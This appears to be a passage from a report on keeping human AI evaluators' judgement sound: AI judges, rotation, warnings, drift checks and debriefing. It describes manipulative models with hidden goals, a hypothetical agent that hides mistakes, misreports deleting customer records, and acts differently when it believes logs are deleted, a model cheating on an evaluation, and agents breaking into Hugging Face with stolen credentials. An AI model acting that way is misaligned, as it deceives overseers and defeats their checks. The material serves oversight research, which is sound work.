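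Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily help, and seven copies of the same model are much less useful than seven different judges. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about a topic and others a false one, then had them discuss it in panels of seven. Judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time.

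The best argument for AI judges is that most of them give one verdict and never have to defend it. The nine judges in the Meta study changed only 2 to 9 per cent of their verdicts when researchers repeated the question, added random characters to the prompt or swapped the order of two arguments, without challenging the verdict. But a transcript can itself contain arguments, such as an agent's claim that a senior engineer approved what it did. Neither study tested how such claims affect a judge that reads them once, so an AI judge should get the same stripped transcripts as a human rater and no further conversation.

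AI judges can also help decide which transcripts people should review. In the Meta study, the nine models' verdicts changed most easily under pressure in the cases where the models had initially disagreed. A team could have several different models grade every transcript once, then send the cases on which they disagree to human raters. It should also send a random sample of the cases on which they agree, because the models may all have made the same mistake.

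## Managing the people who talk to the model

Even when raters who haven't talked to the model make the final judgment, someone has to hold the conversations they read. An evaluator persuaded by the model can weaken the test, for instance by asking easier questions. Managers can't remove this risk without losing what people learn from long contact with the model, but they can limit it and catch problems early.

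### Write down a judgement before any contact

Before the first conversation, each evaluator can write down what they expect the model to do, how sure they are, and what evidence would change their mind. This takes perhaps an hour. Without this record, nobody can later tell how much the evaluator's opinion changed, which is one reason the Lemoine case is hard to interpret.

An early judgement is more useful as a record of what someone first thought than as a defence against influence, for which the evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on measures that make people stop and think, such as having them commit to an answer before they see an AI's recommendation. In some one-off decisions, these measures reduced over-reliance on the AI more reliably than explanations did. But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people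 judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the Anthropic trial, analysts who had already taken a side still switched more than half the time when the agent disagreed.

Recording a prediction can also backfire if evaluators defend it against good evidence. Asking for a probability helps, because moving from 70 to 50 per cent is less embarrassing than moving from yes to no. The manager should keep the record where the model can't read it, because a sycophantic model that knew the evaluator's opinion could agree with it. This matters if the model is an agent with access to the team's files.

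### Limit the kind of contact as well as the hours

There is little evidence on how many hours of talking to a model are too many. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the length of a conversation and how far it moved people towards a manipulative model's goal. But participants sent only seven to ten messages each, so the study can't show whether a week of conversation moves people further than an hour does.

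Any limit on hours is therefore a guess, and the kind of contact may matter more. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation. An evaluator who spends six hours running a model's code and 20 minutes reading its explanations has probably been less exposed to persuasion than one who spends two hours discussing the results with it. A team could log conversation separately from other contact and limit only the conversation.

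Limits may cause evaluators to miss faults that appear only late in a long conversation. If an evaluator reaches the limit, a colleague can read the transcript and continue the conversation.

### Rotate people, but not all at once

Rotation means replacing an evaluator partway through a test, or giving each new version of a model to someone who did not test the last one. The closest evidence comes from financial auditing, where an auditor who has worked with the same client for years may come to trust its managers too much. US rules require a public company to have a new lead audit partner periodically, but not a new audit firm.

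The results for partners are discouraging. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied a large sample of US public companies from 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that audits got worse on average the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved them. Kuang and Li, in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, found no material improvement either. Their only statistically significant evidence, which they call somewhat limited, suggested that accounts were more likely to contain a material misstatement after a mandatory change of partner.

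The case for changing the whole firm is somewhat stronger. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, found that the longer one firm had audited a company, the longer misstatements took to discover. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to bring in an outside evaluation organisation, which may do more good than swapping colleagues who share an office and assumptions.

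Rotation also means losing expertise. Gipper and colleagues found that audits took more hours after a mandatory change of partner. TXCPA's *The Case for and Against Mandatory Rotation of Audit Firms* (2024) cites a 2003 US government survey of large audit firms and Fortune 1000 companies. Of the respondents, 79 per cent believed that changing firms raised the risk of a failed audit in the early years. Nearly all the larger audit firms expected first-year costs to rise by more than 20 per cent. The audit firms had a business reason to oppose rotation, but a study of ordinary staff turnover at 20 major US accounting firms also found that constant staffing changes threaten audit quality and raise clients' costs (University at Buffalo, 2025).

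People may also put in less effort when they know they are about to leave. Winn's *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* reports an experiment in which experienced auditors reduced their effort in the year before a mandatory rotation, though a high risk of inspection by the regulator offset this. An evaluation team could similarly have someone recheck a random sample of each evaluator's last week of work.

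If a team rotates people, it should replace them one at a time. In *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality*, Chang, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied audits signed by two partners. Replacing both partners at once was associated with worse audits, mainly in the first year. Audits were consistently better when only one partner was replaced than when both were. The drop in quality was smaller when an incoming partner knew the industry. Gipper and colleagues report that audit firms also prepare for a handover by having the next partner shadow the current one.

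Evaluations are much shorter than audit relationships, so the time a new evaluator spends learning matters more. Suppose a test lasts four weeks and each evaluator needs a week to learn how the model behaves. One evaluator working throughout has three fully productive weeks. Replacing that person halfway through reduces this to two, and changing evaluators every week leaves none. Having the replacement shadow the outgoing evaluator avoids the gap but takes an extra week of someone's time.

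Rotating evaluators can interrupt a growing attachment to the model, but it does little about a bias that the model passes on to everyone who asks its advice, because each new evaluator hears the same arguments.

Suspicion may not help a new evaluator. Thomson Reuters describes a 2015 laboratory experiment in which rotation improved audits when auditors believed the client was honest and made them worse when they believed the client was dishonest. Red-teamers usually start by assuming dishonesty. The result needs some caution, because Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2024) later published a correction to the paper, and human managers can adapt to a new auditor in ways that a model with no memory of the last one can't. The researchers' advice is still sensible. The Isenberg School of Management quotes them suggesting that new auditors try to falsify managers' claims instead of verifying them. A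 new evaluator could start with the most reassuring finding in the predecessor's notes and try to disprove it.

### Work in pairs with different jobs

In a pair, one evaluator can talk to the model while the other reads the conversation and checks the model's claims against the logs. The second evaluator should not talk to the model, because then both would be exposed.

The evidence for working in pairs is indirect. Walter Levy's assistants caught him because they could watch his equipment independently, and participants in debate experiments by Carro and colleagues judged no more accurately after group discussion. This suggests that a partner helps by checking separately rather than by discussion. Partners should write down their conclusions before comparing them.

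Pairing each evaluator with a partner doubles the staff time. To reduce this, the partner can check one session in five, chosen at random, without telling the evaluator which. Pairs can fail when the junior member defers to the senior one, or when they work together so long that they come to share a view of the model.

### Warn people about selective argument

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to do little to protect them from being persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), AI-written messages moved people's views on policies by an average of 9.74 points. Labelling the author as an AI or a human made no significant difference, although 94.6 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it. Earlier findings were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites an experiment in which people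 found arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. Evaluators already know that they are talking to a model, so a label would give them no new information.

A short warning about how models argue can make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their minds. Before the conversation, some read a warning that models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48 per cent, with a plausible range of 37 to 60 per cent. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which way the model would argue made no detectable difference. A manager can therefore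 give a useful warning without knowing what a model might argue for.

The experiments don't show whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad. The models argued against most participants' views whether or not those views were right, so someone who stopped listening would also have counted as protected. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which suggests the warning did not make people suspicious of everything. But the topics were political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand say the effect may differ for factual beliefs.

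A longer form of training draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. People meet a weakened version of a misleading argument and learn how it works, which should help them resist the full version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need to experience AI failures, not just be told about them. It cites a meta-analysis that found the training protected people even against arguments it had not covered.

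However, recognising manipulation is a different skill from judging whether a claim is true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation helped participants identify emotional manipulation, but did not help them tell true content from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Training for evaluators might therefore use transcripts with known answers, some with misleading explanations and some with correct ones, so that trainers can tell whether a trainee is judging accurately or has only become more suspicious.

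### Warnings during the conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared briefings with live warnings in an experiment with five groups of 30 people. Participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used flattery, bias towards certain brands and other manipulative techniques at ten set points. In two groups, a cartoon dog barked and asked the participant to reconsider when a separate model detected one of these techniques. The table shows how often participants followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations.

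| Protection | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that was both more expensive and lower-rated than the alternative, compared with 13 per cent of those who got the dismissable warning. No other measure produced a statistically significant reduction. The groups were small, so the briefings may also have worked without the experiment detecting it, and the results can't show that requiring a reply made the warning worse. They still give managers a reason not to assume that a more demanding procedure protects people better.

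Participants rarely reported the manipulation. They could flag any message, but 80 per cent of them flagged none of the manipulative ones, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much manipulation they thought they had seen. Managers who rely on evaluators to report that a model is influencing them may therefore not find out for a long time.

Smith and colleagues tested a more detailed warning system on 488 people who asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. After the model's third reply, half the participants got a notice that it might be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply, and they could click it to see the technique and the likely motive. Participants with the system moved an average of 3.3 points towards the model's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those without it.

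This is a reduction of 78 per cent, but the system took its tags from the manipulative model's own plan, which named the technique before each reply. Evaluators won't have such a plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect techniques from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either of them.

The warnings also did not curb the rise in participants' confidence in their beliefs, which was about 11 points with or without the system. If the same happens to evaluators, a warning could keep them from changing a verdict but still leave them too sure of it.

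### The warden study

In a study published in May 2026, Wachowiak and colleagues tested a warning system that could work without access to the plans of the model it monitors, and measured how it affected honest conversations. A second model, called a warden, reads the conversation as it happens. After each message from the first model, the warden either sends nothing or sends the user a private note of two or three sentences with a risk level and a suggested action. It can't block anything, and the first model never sees the notes.

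The researchers recruited 120 people online and randomly assigned some of them a warden. Each person made decisions in four scenarios, talking with a model for 9 to 11 turns in each. The model had a hidden goal in two scenarios, chosen at random, and gave honest help in the other two.

| Scenario | Hidden goal | Fall in the model's success rate with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Get the user to choose the weaker of two candidates | 19 points |
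| File access | Get access to the user's whole home directory to build a simple website | 39 points |
| Board pitch | Get the user to present a risky strategy instead of a safer one | 38 points |
| Investment | Steer the user to a worse fund that pays the broker a high fee | 45 points |

Wachowiak and colleagues found that the model achieved its hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The reduction was statistically significant in every scenario except hiring. Each person had only two conversations in which the model had a hidden goal, so each scenario had about 30 such conversations per group. Luck could explain much of the difference between hiring and the other scenarios.

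The hiring scenario's result, the weakest of the four, could plausibly reflect a real difference between the tasks. In the file scenario, a request for the whole home directory is visibly excessive, and in the investment scenario the user can calculate which fund pays best. In the hiring scenario, the user has to weigh two candidates' strengths and weaknesses, which have no common scale. Much evaluation work is more like hiring than like the other three scenarios, so the hiring result is the most relevant one.

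The warden also made people more cautious with honest models, and they made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with it, although this figure is uncertain too. In the hiring scenario, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' merits as steering. It warned one user that an honest model was raising doubts about a candidate "to unseat your decision". In the investment scenario, it treated honest advice about the best average return as possible manipulation. The harm was less clear in the file scenario, where users who refused access mostly offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading the one file the model needed.

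Whether a warden is worth having depends on how often the model manipulates people. The warden prevented 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and caused about 9 per 100 honest ones. If accepting manipulation and rejecting good advice are equally serious mistakes, a warden does more good than harm only when more than about one in five conversations is manipulative. If accepting manipulation is ten times as serious, the threshold falls to about one in 40.

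The warden in this experiment was an older and weaker model than the one it watched. This matters to evaluators because the model they are testing may be the strongest one available. In 9,408 simulated conversations, where other models played the users, manipulative models succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time without a warden, 13.5 per cent with a weak one and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as the manipulator. Manipulation succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only signal a risk. The simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than the real users did, so these simulations are useful for comparing wardens but not for predicting what people will do.

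### What changes for a professional tester

No one in the warden study was a professional evaluator. The researchers included honest models partly so that participants wouldn't assume every model was manipulative, but many evaluators start from that assumption. A warden could help evaluators less, because some of the benefit of a warning may come from telling people something evaluators already know.

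Professionals also see far more messages. The detector in the *AI Watchdog* experiment raised about four alarms per person on the 18 turns where the chatbot wasn't supposed to manipulate anyone. At that rate, an evaluator who read 200 ordinary replies in a day would get about 45 false alarms and would probably start to ignore them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to repeated warnings, though changing how the warnings look slows this down. The problem is worse for red-teamers who spend the day trying to make a model manipulative, because they will set off the alarm each time they succeed.

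A warden also gives an opinion on what some evaluators are trying to judge. If the question is whether a model manipulates people, a warden who notes "clear manipulation" suggests an answer before the evaluator has formed one. The team should record the warden's notes but keep them from the raters who decide the verdict.

The warden's instructions told it to look for pressure, false urgency, suspicious claims and attempts to get around procedures. The agent in the Anthropic trial needed none of these, so a warden with these instructions would probably have flagged nothing. For evaluation work, it might be better to tell the warden to name the strongest alternative whenever the model recommends a measure, sample or interpretation of the evidence. Nobody has tested this, but it would give the evaluator something to check even if the model is honest.

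### Check for drift with enough items

Having an evaluator rerate anchor items at intervals reliably reveals drift in their judgment only if there are enough items. The small set many teams would choose, such as 20 transcripts, will usually miss a change that matters.

Suppose an evaluator rates the same transcripts from 0 to 10 in two rounds, as a check for drift, and has become 0.6 points more lenient on average. If the change in a transcript's rating between rounds has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then with 20 transcripts the standard error of the average change is 1.5/√20, or about 0.34. To be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the average change must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 0.66 points. The true drift is smaller than that, so the check will miss it about 57 per cent of the time.

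For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drift, it must equal about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold and another 0.84 to clear it four times out of five. The number of items the team needs is therefore:

n = (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.6)² = 7² = 49

The number rises quickly if the evaluator is less consistent or the drift is smaller. The second column in the table below uses 2.2 points, roughly the figure for the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' study.

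| True drift | Items needed if ratings vary by 1.5 points | Items needed if ratings vary by 2.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 18 | 38 |
| 0.6 points | 49 | 106 |
| 0.3 points | 196 | 422 |

At ten minutes per item, 49 items take a full working day each round. A team can reduce this time by using shorter items, training raters to be more consistent, or pooling results. If five evaluators rate 20 items each and all drift by 0.6 points, the pooled standard error is 0.15, assuming independent ratings, so the team will almost certainly notice the drift. But pooling hides the problem if one evaluator becomes more lenient while another becomes stricter.

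Teams should compare each round of checks with the first, not just with the previous one. An evaluator who drifts by 0.2 points a week will look steady from week to week but will have drifted 0.6 points after three weeks. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a team checks ten evaluators every month, about six of its 120 checks a year will look significant at the 5% level even if nobody has drifted.

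Evaluators may also remember an item and repeat their old score, which would hide any drift. Mixing the items unmarked into ordinary work makes this less likely. The set should include early transcripts from the model under test and transcripts from other models, because someone can become lenient towards one model without changing their general standards. If ratings of the tested model's transcripts rise by 0.8 points and the others rise by only 0.1, a change in the evaluator's view of that model is a likelier explanation than a change in their general standards.

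### Support people in ways that also protect their judgement

Distress and persuasion are separate problems, but some of the same measures help with both. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming carries risks that content moderation does not, because red-teamers help to create the harmful material. A red-teamer may have to write as a white supremacist would until the model gives a racist answer, then document it and start again. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness among red-teamers, even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

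Pendse and colleagues drew their proposals from the practices of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. They did not test the proposals on red-teamers, so how well the proposals work with them is unknown.

Actors use a practice called de-roling to separate themselves from a character after a performance. Red-teamers could do something similar by using a different computer profile and chat application for adversarial work, and by talking with colleagues afterwards about how the role felt. These talks could also protect an evaluator's judgement, since a colleague may notice that the evaluator has started making excuses for the model. Even a model that isn't charming could influence evaluators, since some content moderators have adopted fringe views from material they saw repeatedly.

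Some conflict photographers think of disturbing material as radiation, which does more harm as the dose grows. They learn their own early signs of trouble, such as poor sleep or missed deadlines, and cut back when these appear. Cutting back would also limit evaluators' exposure to the model's arguments. Pendse and colleagues also recommend giving people a variety of projects. Evaluators could then compare several models, though they would know each one less well.

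Severe stress may damage judgement directly. Pendse and colleagues quote a warning that traumatised journalists can "get stuck on limited dimensions of the story", and cite research linking persistent, uncontrollable stress to lower creativity. A red-teamer in that state might keep trying variations of one attack and then report that the model is secure. The paper suggests that better support could improve red-teaming, but presents this as a question for future research.

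Some of their other proposals could bias an evaluator. They suggest reminding red-teamers of the creative and positive things people make with AI, so that the worst outputs don't come to seem typical. This may be good for morale, but shortly before a rating session it could make an evaluator more lenient. Telling red-teamers that they are bearing witness to harm might make them stricter, by giving them a personal reason to find it. A team can still do both on days when nobody is giving ratings. Moderators' habit of becoming emotionally numb to disturbing material protects them, but someone who no longer finds an answer shocking may score it as less harmful.

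Pendse and colleagues recommend peer support from people who know the work, an ombudsperson, and confidential care from providers who are clearly separate from the employer. In research they cite, content moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while using professional services made no significant difference. Many moderators distrusted the counsellors their employer provided because they feared the employer would learn what they said. A manager should therefore never use counselling to find out whether an evaluator's judgement has changed. Managers can use the drift checks instead, which don't require evaluators to disclose how they feel.

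## What to do when an evaluator changes their mind

A drift check can show that an evaluator has become more lenient towards a model, but not whether the new scores are more accurate than the old ones. A manager has the same problem when an evaluator announces, after a month of testing, that a model is safe, dangerous or conscious. The evaluator may have noticed something that newcomers miss, or the model may have persuaded them. Asking the evaluator which happened won't help much, since the analysts in the Anthropic trial sincerely presented the agent's arguments as their own.

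The manager can check the new belief instead, in five steps:

1. Compare it with what the evaluator wrote before any contact with the model.
2. List the evidence, and mark whatever comes only from the model's own statements.
3. Ask whether the model would have said the same things if the belief were false.
4. Give the remaining evidence to an unexposed rater.
5. Rerun the test on fresh copies of the model.

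Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, though each step guards against a mistake that has misled investigators before.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its databases, and an engineer reviews everything the agent does. An evaluator, Ruth, tests the agent for four weeks, concludes that it reliably reports its own mistakes, and recommends ending the reviews.

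Ruth's manager starts with what she wrote before her first conversation with the agent. She was then 40 per cent sure that it would hide fewer than one in 20 of its serious mistakes, and she is now 95 per cent sure. Her odds have gone from 2 to 3 to 19 to 1. To justify that change, her evidence would have to be about 28 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She also wrote that she would change her mind if she saw the agent admit mistakes it had no reason to think anyone would find, but she hasn't seen it do that yet.

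Ruth then lists her evidence, and she and the manager go through it together.

| Ruth's evidence | Where it came from | Would it look the same if the agent hid mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent volunteered mistakes in 12 conversations | The agent's statements | Probably, because Ruth was there |
| It says it would rather be honest than look competent | The agent's statements | Yes |
| Its summary of 200 earlier runs mentions no hidden mistakes | The agent's choice of what to include | Yes |
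| In 30 runs, a trap led it into one serious mistake each time, and it reported 28 of them | Logs and final reports | Probably not |
| It says the other two reports are missing because the logs stopped early | The agent's statements | Yes, until someone checks the logs |

An engineer checks the two logs. One did stop early, but the other is complete and shows that the agent never reported the mistake. Ruth had accepted the explanation and left both runs out of her count. The corrected count is 28 reports in 29 usable runs.

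An unexposed rater gets the logs and final reports of those 29 runs, without Ruth's scores, and works out from the logs what happened in each run before reading the agent's report. The rater counts only 27 mistakes as reported. In the disputed run, the agent deleted live customer records and wrote that it had "tidied up unused entries". Ruth had treated this as an admission because the agent told her afterwards what it had meant.

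An agent that hides 10 per cent of its mistakes is about 2.5 times as likely to hide two out of 29 as an agent that hides 2 per cent. If those were the only possibilities, Ruth's estimate should have fallen from 40 per cent to about 21, but it rose to 95.

But 29 runs is a small sample, and the agent was told in all of them that an engineer would review its work. So a colleague writes new tasks and starts every run with a fresh copy of the same version, which has no record of Ruth's conversations. In 60 runs, the colleague tells the agent about the engineer's review. In another 60, the colleague tells it that the system deletes the log when the task ends, though the team keeps the log. The unexposed rater finds that the agent reported 58 of its 60 mistakes in the first set of runs and 47 of 60 in the second. If the instructions made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only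 about once in 400 tests.

Ruth had correctly learned that the agent usually reports its mistakes to people who are going to check. She then let its explanations persuade her of a conclusion about situations she hadn't seen. Her recommendation would have removed the checks under which the agent was honest.

The rerun could also have supported her view. An agent that hid one mistake in 20 would report all 60 mistakes only about 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect score in the unreviewed runs would have been good evidence that she was right, though not conclusive, because the agent might have suspected that someone was keeping the logs.

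### Alarming conclusions and claims of consciousness

Ruth might instead have concluded that the agent meant to copy itself to an outside server, because it said so near the end of a long conversation. The same steps apply. A sycophantic model might say this to anyone who kept asking about escape plans, so the confession alone is weak evidence. The team would search the logs for attempts to reach an outside server, then test whether fresh instances of the agent try to reach one when they have the chance and nobody has raised the subject.

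A company with a release date may be tempted to check only the alarming conclusions, and a researcher who studies dangerous behaviour may be tempted to check only the reassuring ones. Either habit biases the results, even if every check is honest. Suppose 20 evaluators, each testing a different model, change their minds. Ten now think their model is dangerous, ten now think theirs is safe, and three in each group are wrong. If the team rechecks only the alarming conclusions and catches every mistake among them, it will count 13 models as safe and seven as dangerous. The correct totals are ten and ten, and the three remaining mistakes are all dangerous models counted as safe.

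The team can use the same procedure to check alarming and reassuring reports but take different precautions in the meantime. It can delay a release while it checks an alarming report, and keep its existing safeguards while it checks a reassuring one.

Claims of consciousness are harder, because the last two steps can't settle them. There is no agreed test for an unexposed rater to apply, and a fresh copy that makes the same moving statement has had the same training, so its agreement adds little. The first three steps still help, and would have shown how much of Blake Lemoine's case for LaMDA rested on LaMDA's own words. The team should then record the evaluator's belief and the reasons for it, and pass both to whoever studies AI consciousness. The belief shouldn't change a safety verdict in either direction.

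### Whether a debriefing can undo persuasion

Someone also has to go through the results with the evaluator, who may not want to hear them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this can work. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a model that argued either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Most conversations took less than ten minutes.

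In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size was not significant. A fact-checking model rated about 90 per cent of the theories false, so on average GPT-4o could mislead people about as well as it could correct them. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment.

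The researchers then debriefed the people who had heard the model argue for a theory. They told them that the model might have used false information, and had them talk to a fresh copy of a model that rebutted the false claims.

| | Rise after the model argued for the theory | Fall after the correction | Final belief compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 19.2 points | 5.8 points lower |
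| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 15.4 points | 3.2 points lower |

In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also received a correction, and they kept their new doubts afterward. The correction therefore did more than make people distrust whatever a model had just told them.

This supports debriefing evaluators promptly, with specific corrections instead of a general warning. It doesn't show that a debriefing will work after a month, because participants heard the correction minutes after a short conversation. The researchers also measured its effect immediately, so they don't know whether it lasted. The participants had started out unsure and had not given a verdict under their own names.

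The correcting model could read the first model's instructions, an advantage that an evaluation team lacks. A drop in belief to below the starting point is welcome when the theory is false, but it suggests that debriefing is itself strongly persuasive. A mistaken debriefer could talk an evaluator out of a true finding, so the debriefing should come after the rerun, and the debriefer should bring the logs.

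The debrief should also cover what the model left out. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points but didn't eliminate it, partly because the model could still select suggestive facts and omit their context. A debriefer who corrects only false statements would miss such omissions. In Ruth's case, the important fact the model omitted was that every run she had seen took place under review.

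In all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. This is mildly encouraging for evaluators, who use AI constantly, but frequent users resisted accurate arguments as well as misleading ones.

### When suspicion goes too far

A team that takes persuasion seriously may start to treat every change of mind as a symptom of the system's influence. "You only think that because you've spent a month with it" can be said of both true and false findings, so it doesn't help the team tell them apart. An evaluator also can't do much to refute it, just as no evidence could refute the excuse made at the McDonnell laboratory for subjects caught cheating.

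Some true findings, such as a fault that appears late in a conversation, come only from people with long exposure to the system. Others seem unconvincing at first. Gretl Albert had only her word against Samuel Soal's, but she was right that figures had been altered.

Dismissing a report without checking it is rarely worth the time saved. If checking takes a week of work and missing a real danger would be as bad as losing 100 weeks, the team should check any alarming report that has more than a 1 per cent chance of being true. A similar calculation applies to a reassuring report if the restriction it might lift is burdensome. A team with too many reports to check can start with those whose evidence doesn't depend on the model's statements.

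Punishing an evaluator for reporting a change of mind does more lasting damage. If Ruth loses her assignment because she changed her mind, the next evaluator will say nothing, and the manager won't hear about real discoveries or successful persuasion. Managers can make the five steps routine for any large change of view, tell the evaluator the results, and let the evaluator record a disagreement in the final report. Managers may still need to reassign someone who keeps defending a refuted claim, but the reason is how that person handles evidence, not the original report.

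Outside evaluators can face similar pressure from the companies they test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes them as dependent on company goodwill and proposes that their access and finances be secure whatever they find. METR, an evaluation organisation, is unusually frank about this pressure in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

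*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. The company could remove sensitive information from the evaluators' reports but not findings it disliked, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board or another oversight body. This would make it harder to suppress a true finding. It would also expose evaluators to the company's staff and models for much longer.

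### What an outsider should ask

A regulator, customer or journalist usually has only the published report. The questions below should help them judge how much the report's conclusions depended on people the model could have persuaded. The last column applies these questions to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

| Question | What a good report includes | The Hugging Face investigation |
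|---|---|---|
| Who talked to the model? | Their number, roles and stake in the result | Three investigators, who worked with GPT-5.6 Sol but could not query the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| For how long? | Hours of conversation, separate from other work | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Who judged the evidence? | Raters who had not talked to the model | The investigators themselves |
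| What did the model help with? | Every use in code, analysis and writing | Much of the analysis, done by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What did the team fix beforehand? | A dated plan, a pass mark and a list of later changes | Seven questions, and a period that OpenAI defined |
| Who could change the report? | The terms, and whether any cuts matter | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and a statement on the first page covers important cuts |

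A missing answer isn't proof of a bad practice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines twelve evaluation projects, warns that "not documented" means a practice was unreported, not that it was absent. An outsider should ask the evaluators before assuming they did something wrong.

The Hugging Face report describes an investigation of about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, which the investigators could not have read in full in six days. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and often took the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

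METR warns that these biases probably influenced the investigators' impressions, and that the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders need this kind of disclosure because it gives them reason to trust the report's account of what the agents did more than its impressions of why, especially where the investigators could not check an anecdote by hand.

METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, published in June, shows why the question about fixed rules matters. The test estimates the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to R&D World, the model cheated so often that the estimate depended mainly on how the evaluators counted the cheating. The post opens by disclosing a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

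| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but METR published all three figures and considers none of them robust. Without a standing rule, evaluators could have chosen among estimates that differ more than twentyfold, and a persuasive model could have influenced their choice.

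### What current rules require

Existing standards cover some of these questions well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers reporting chemical and biological benchmarks describe any human graders and how closely the graders agreed. It also proposes that developers state what result would overturn their conclusions, whether they preregistered this, and any notable disagreement about the results. But its summary checklist has no item on whether the graders had talked to the model, and the standard does not cover red-teaming.

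OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists five hazards that evaluators should check for: cheating on the task, refusals, prior knowledge of the answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. It doesn't include influence on the evaluator. It also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, where so much of the evidence depends on interpretation.

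Joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union has a similar gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance, record why they changed a protocol and how the change affected the results, and compare automatic grades with human ones. It excludes red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, the areas where a persuaded evaluator could do the most harm.

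Company frameworks largely let companies decide when to use outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders conduct evaluations. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. But an outsider who spends a month talking to a model is as exposed to persuasion as an employee.

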